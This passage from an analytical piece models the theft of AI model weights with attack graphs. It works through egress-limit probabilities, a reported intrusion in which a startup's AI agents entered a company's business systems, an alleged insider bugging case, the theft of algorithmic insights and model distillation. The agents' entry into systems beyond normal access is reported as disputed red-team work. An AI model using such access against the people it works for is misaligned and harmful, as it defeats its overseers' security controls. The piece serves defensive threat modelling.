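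Suppose that removing the weights takes one day without a limit on outgoing data and 100 days with one, and that the company has a 1% chance of noticing and stopping the transfer on any given day. The limit reduces the attacker's chance of finishing from 99% to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. This assumes that the company's chance of stopping the transfer each day is independent of the other days. If its monitoring can't detect the transfer, the extra days may not help. A strict limit is also harder to apply to a model in commercial use, because its servers must constantly send answers to customers.

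### Two events in October 2026

Two recent events provide a check on which routes the example includes. Neither involved any reported access to weights.

In the first case, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic confirmed limited access. According to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), the company said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had accessed source code or model weights. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic says Cathedral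 overstated the risk and broke Anthropic's rules for outside researchers, while Cathedral says it followed research standards.

The example's node for a compromised supplier doesn't quite match what happened. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) attributes the entry to flaws in other companies' business software, which can be exploited without taking over those companies. The systems entered also weren't the ones that hold weights. The graph therefore needs another node, for control of business systems, with its own arrow to privileged access.

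How much this adds depends on how well the company separates its business systems from the rest. Suppose an attacker is certain to get into the business systems. If that gives a 2% chance of privileged access, the total in the ordinary graph rises from 1.8% to 2.1%, and if it gives a 10% chance, the total rises to 3.6%. Cathedral's entry is evidence about getting into the business systems, but it provides little evidence about getting from there to privileged access. The researchers reported their findings and Anthropic closed the access, so nobody learned how far a hostile intruder could have gone.

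The second event concerns a possible insider. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer is presumed innocent. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

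An unproven charge doesn't justify changing the 1% in the example. Even if the allegation is true, the weight-store graph wouldn't contain the route, because the graph's only target is the weights and the engineer allegedly targeted conversations. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the room regularly hosted discussions of research and product plans, and that, according to the complaint, the engineer had no authority to take part in meetings there. An insider route limited to people with permission to use the weights would therefore also miss the alleged insider.

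### Is the weight file the right target?

A company's discussions in such a room may themselves be worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. They are often small enough to pass on in a conversation, so limiting how fast data can leave a server gives little protection. An attack graph for insights would have many targets and no single final step to guard, so insights lack two of the features that make weights suitable for the method.

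A rival can also obtain some of a model's abilities without getting into the company, through distillation, which trains another model on the first model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six AI firms based in China of large-scale distillation to copy abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND counts distillation among its 38 kinds of attack, but distillation requires none of the steps in the weight-store example.

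It seems better to give weight theft and distillation separate nodes, each with its own loss, because a stolen copy is the complete model and a distilled one only imitates it. If an analyst instead made them the parents of a single OR node for "a rival has the model's abilities", frequent distillation could keep that node's probability high however well the company protected the weights, and the graph would make good protection look worthless.
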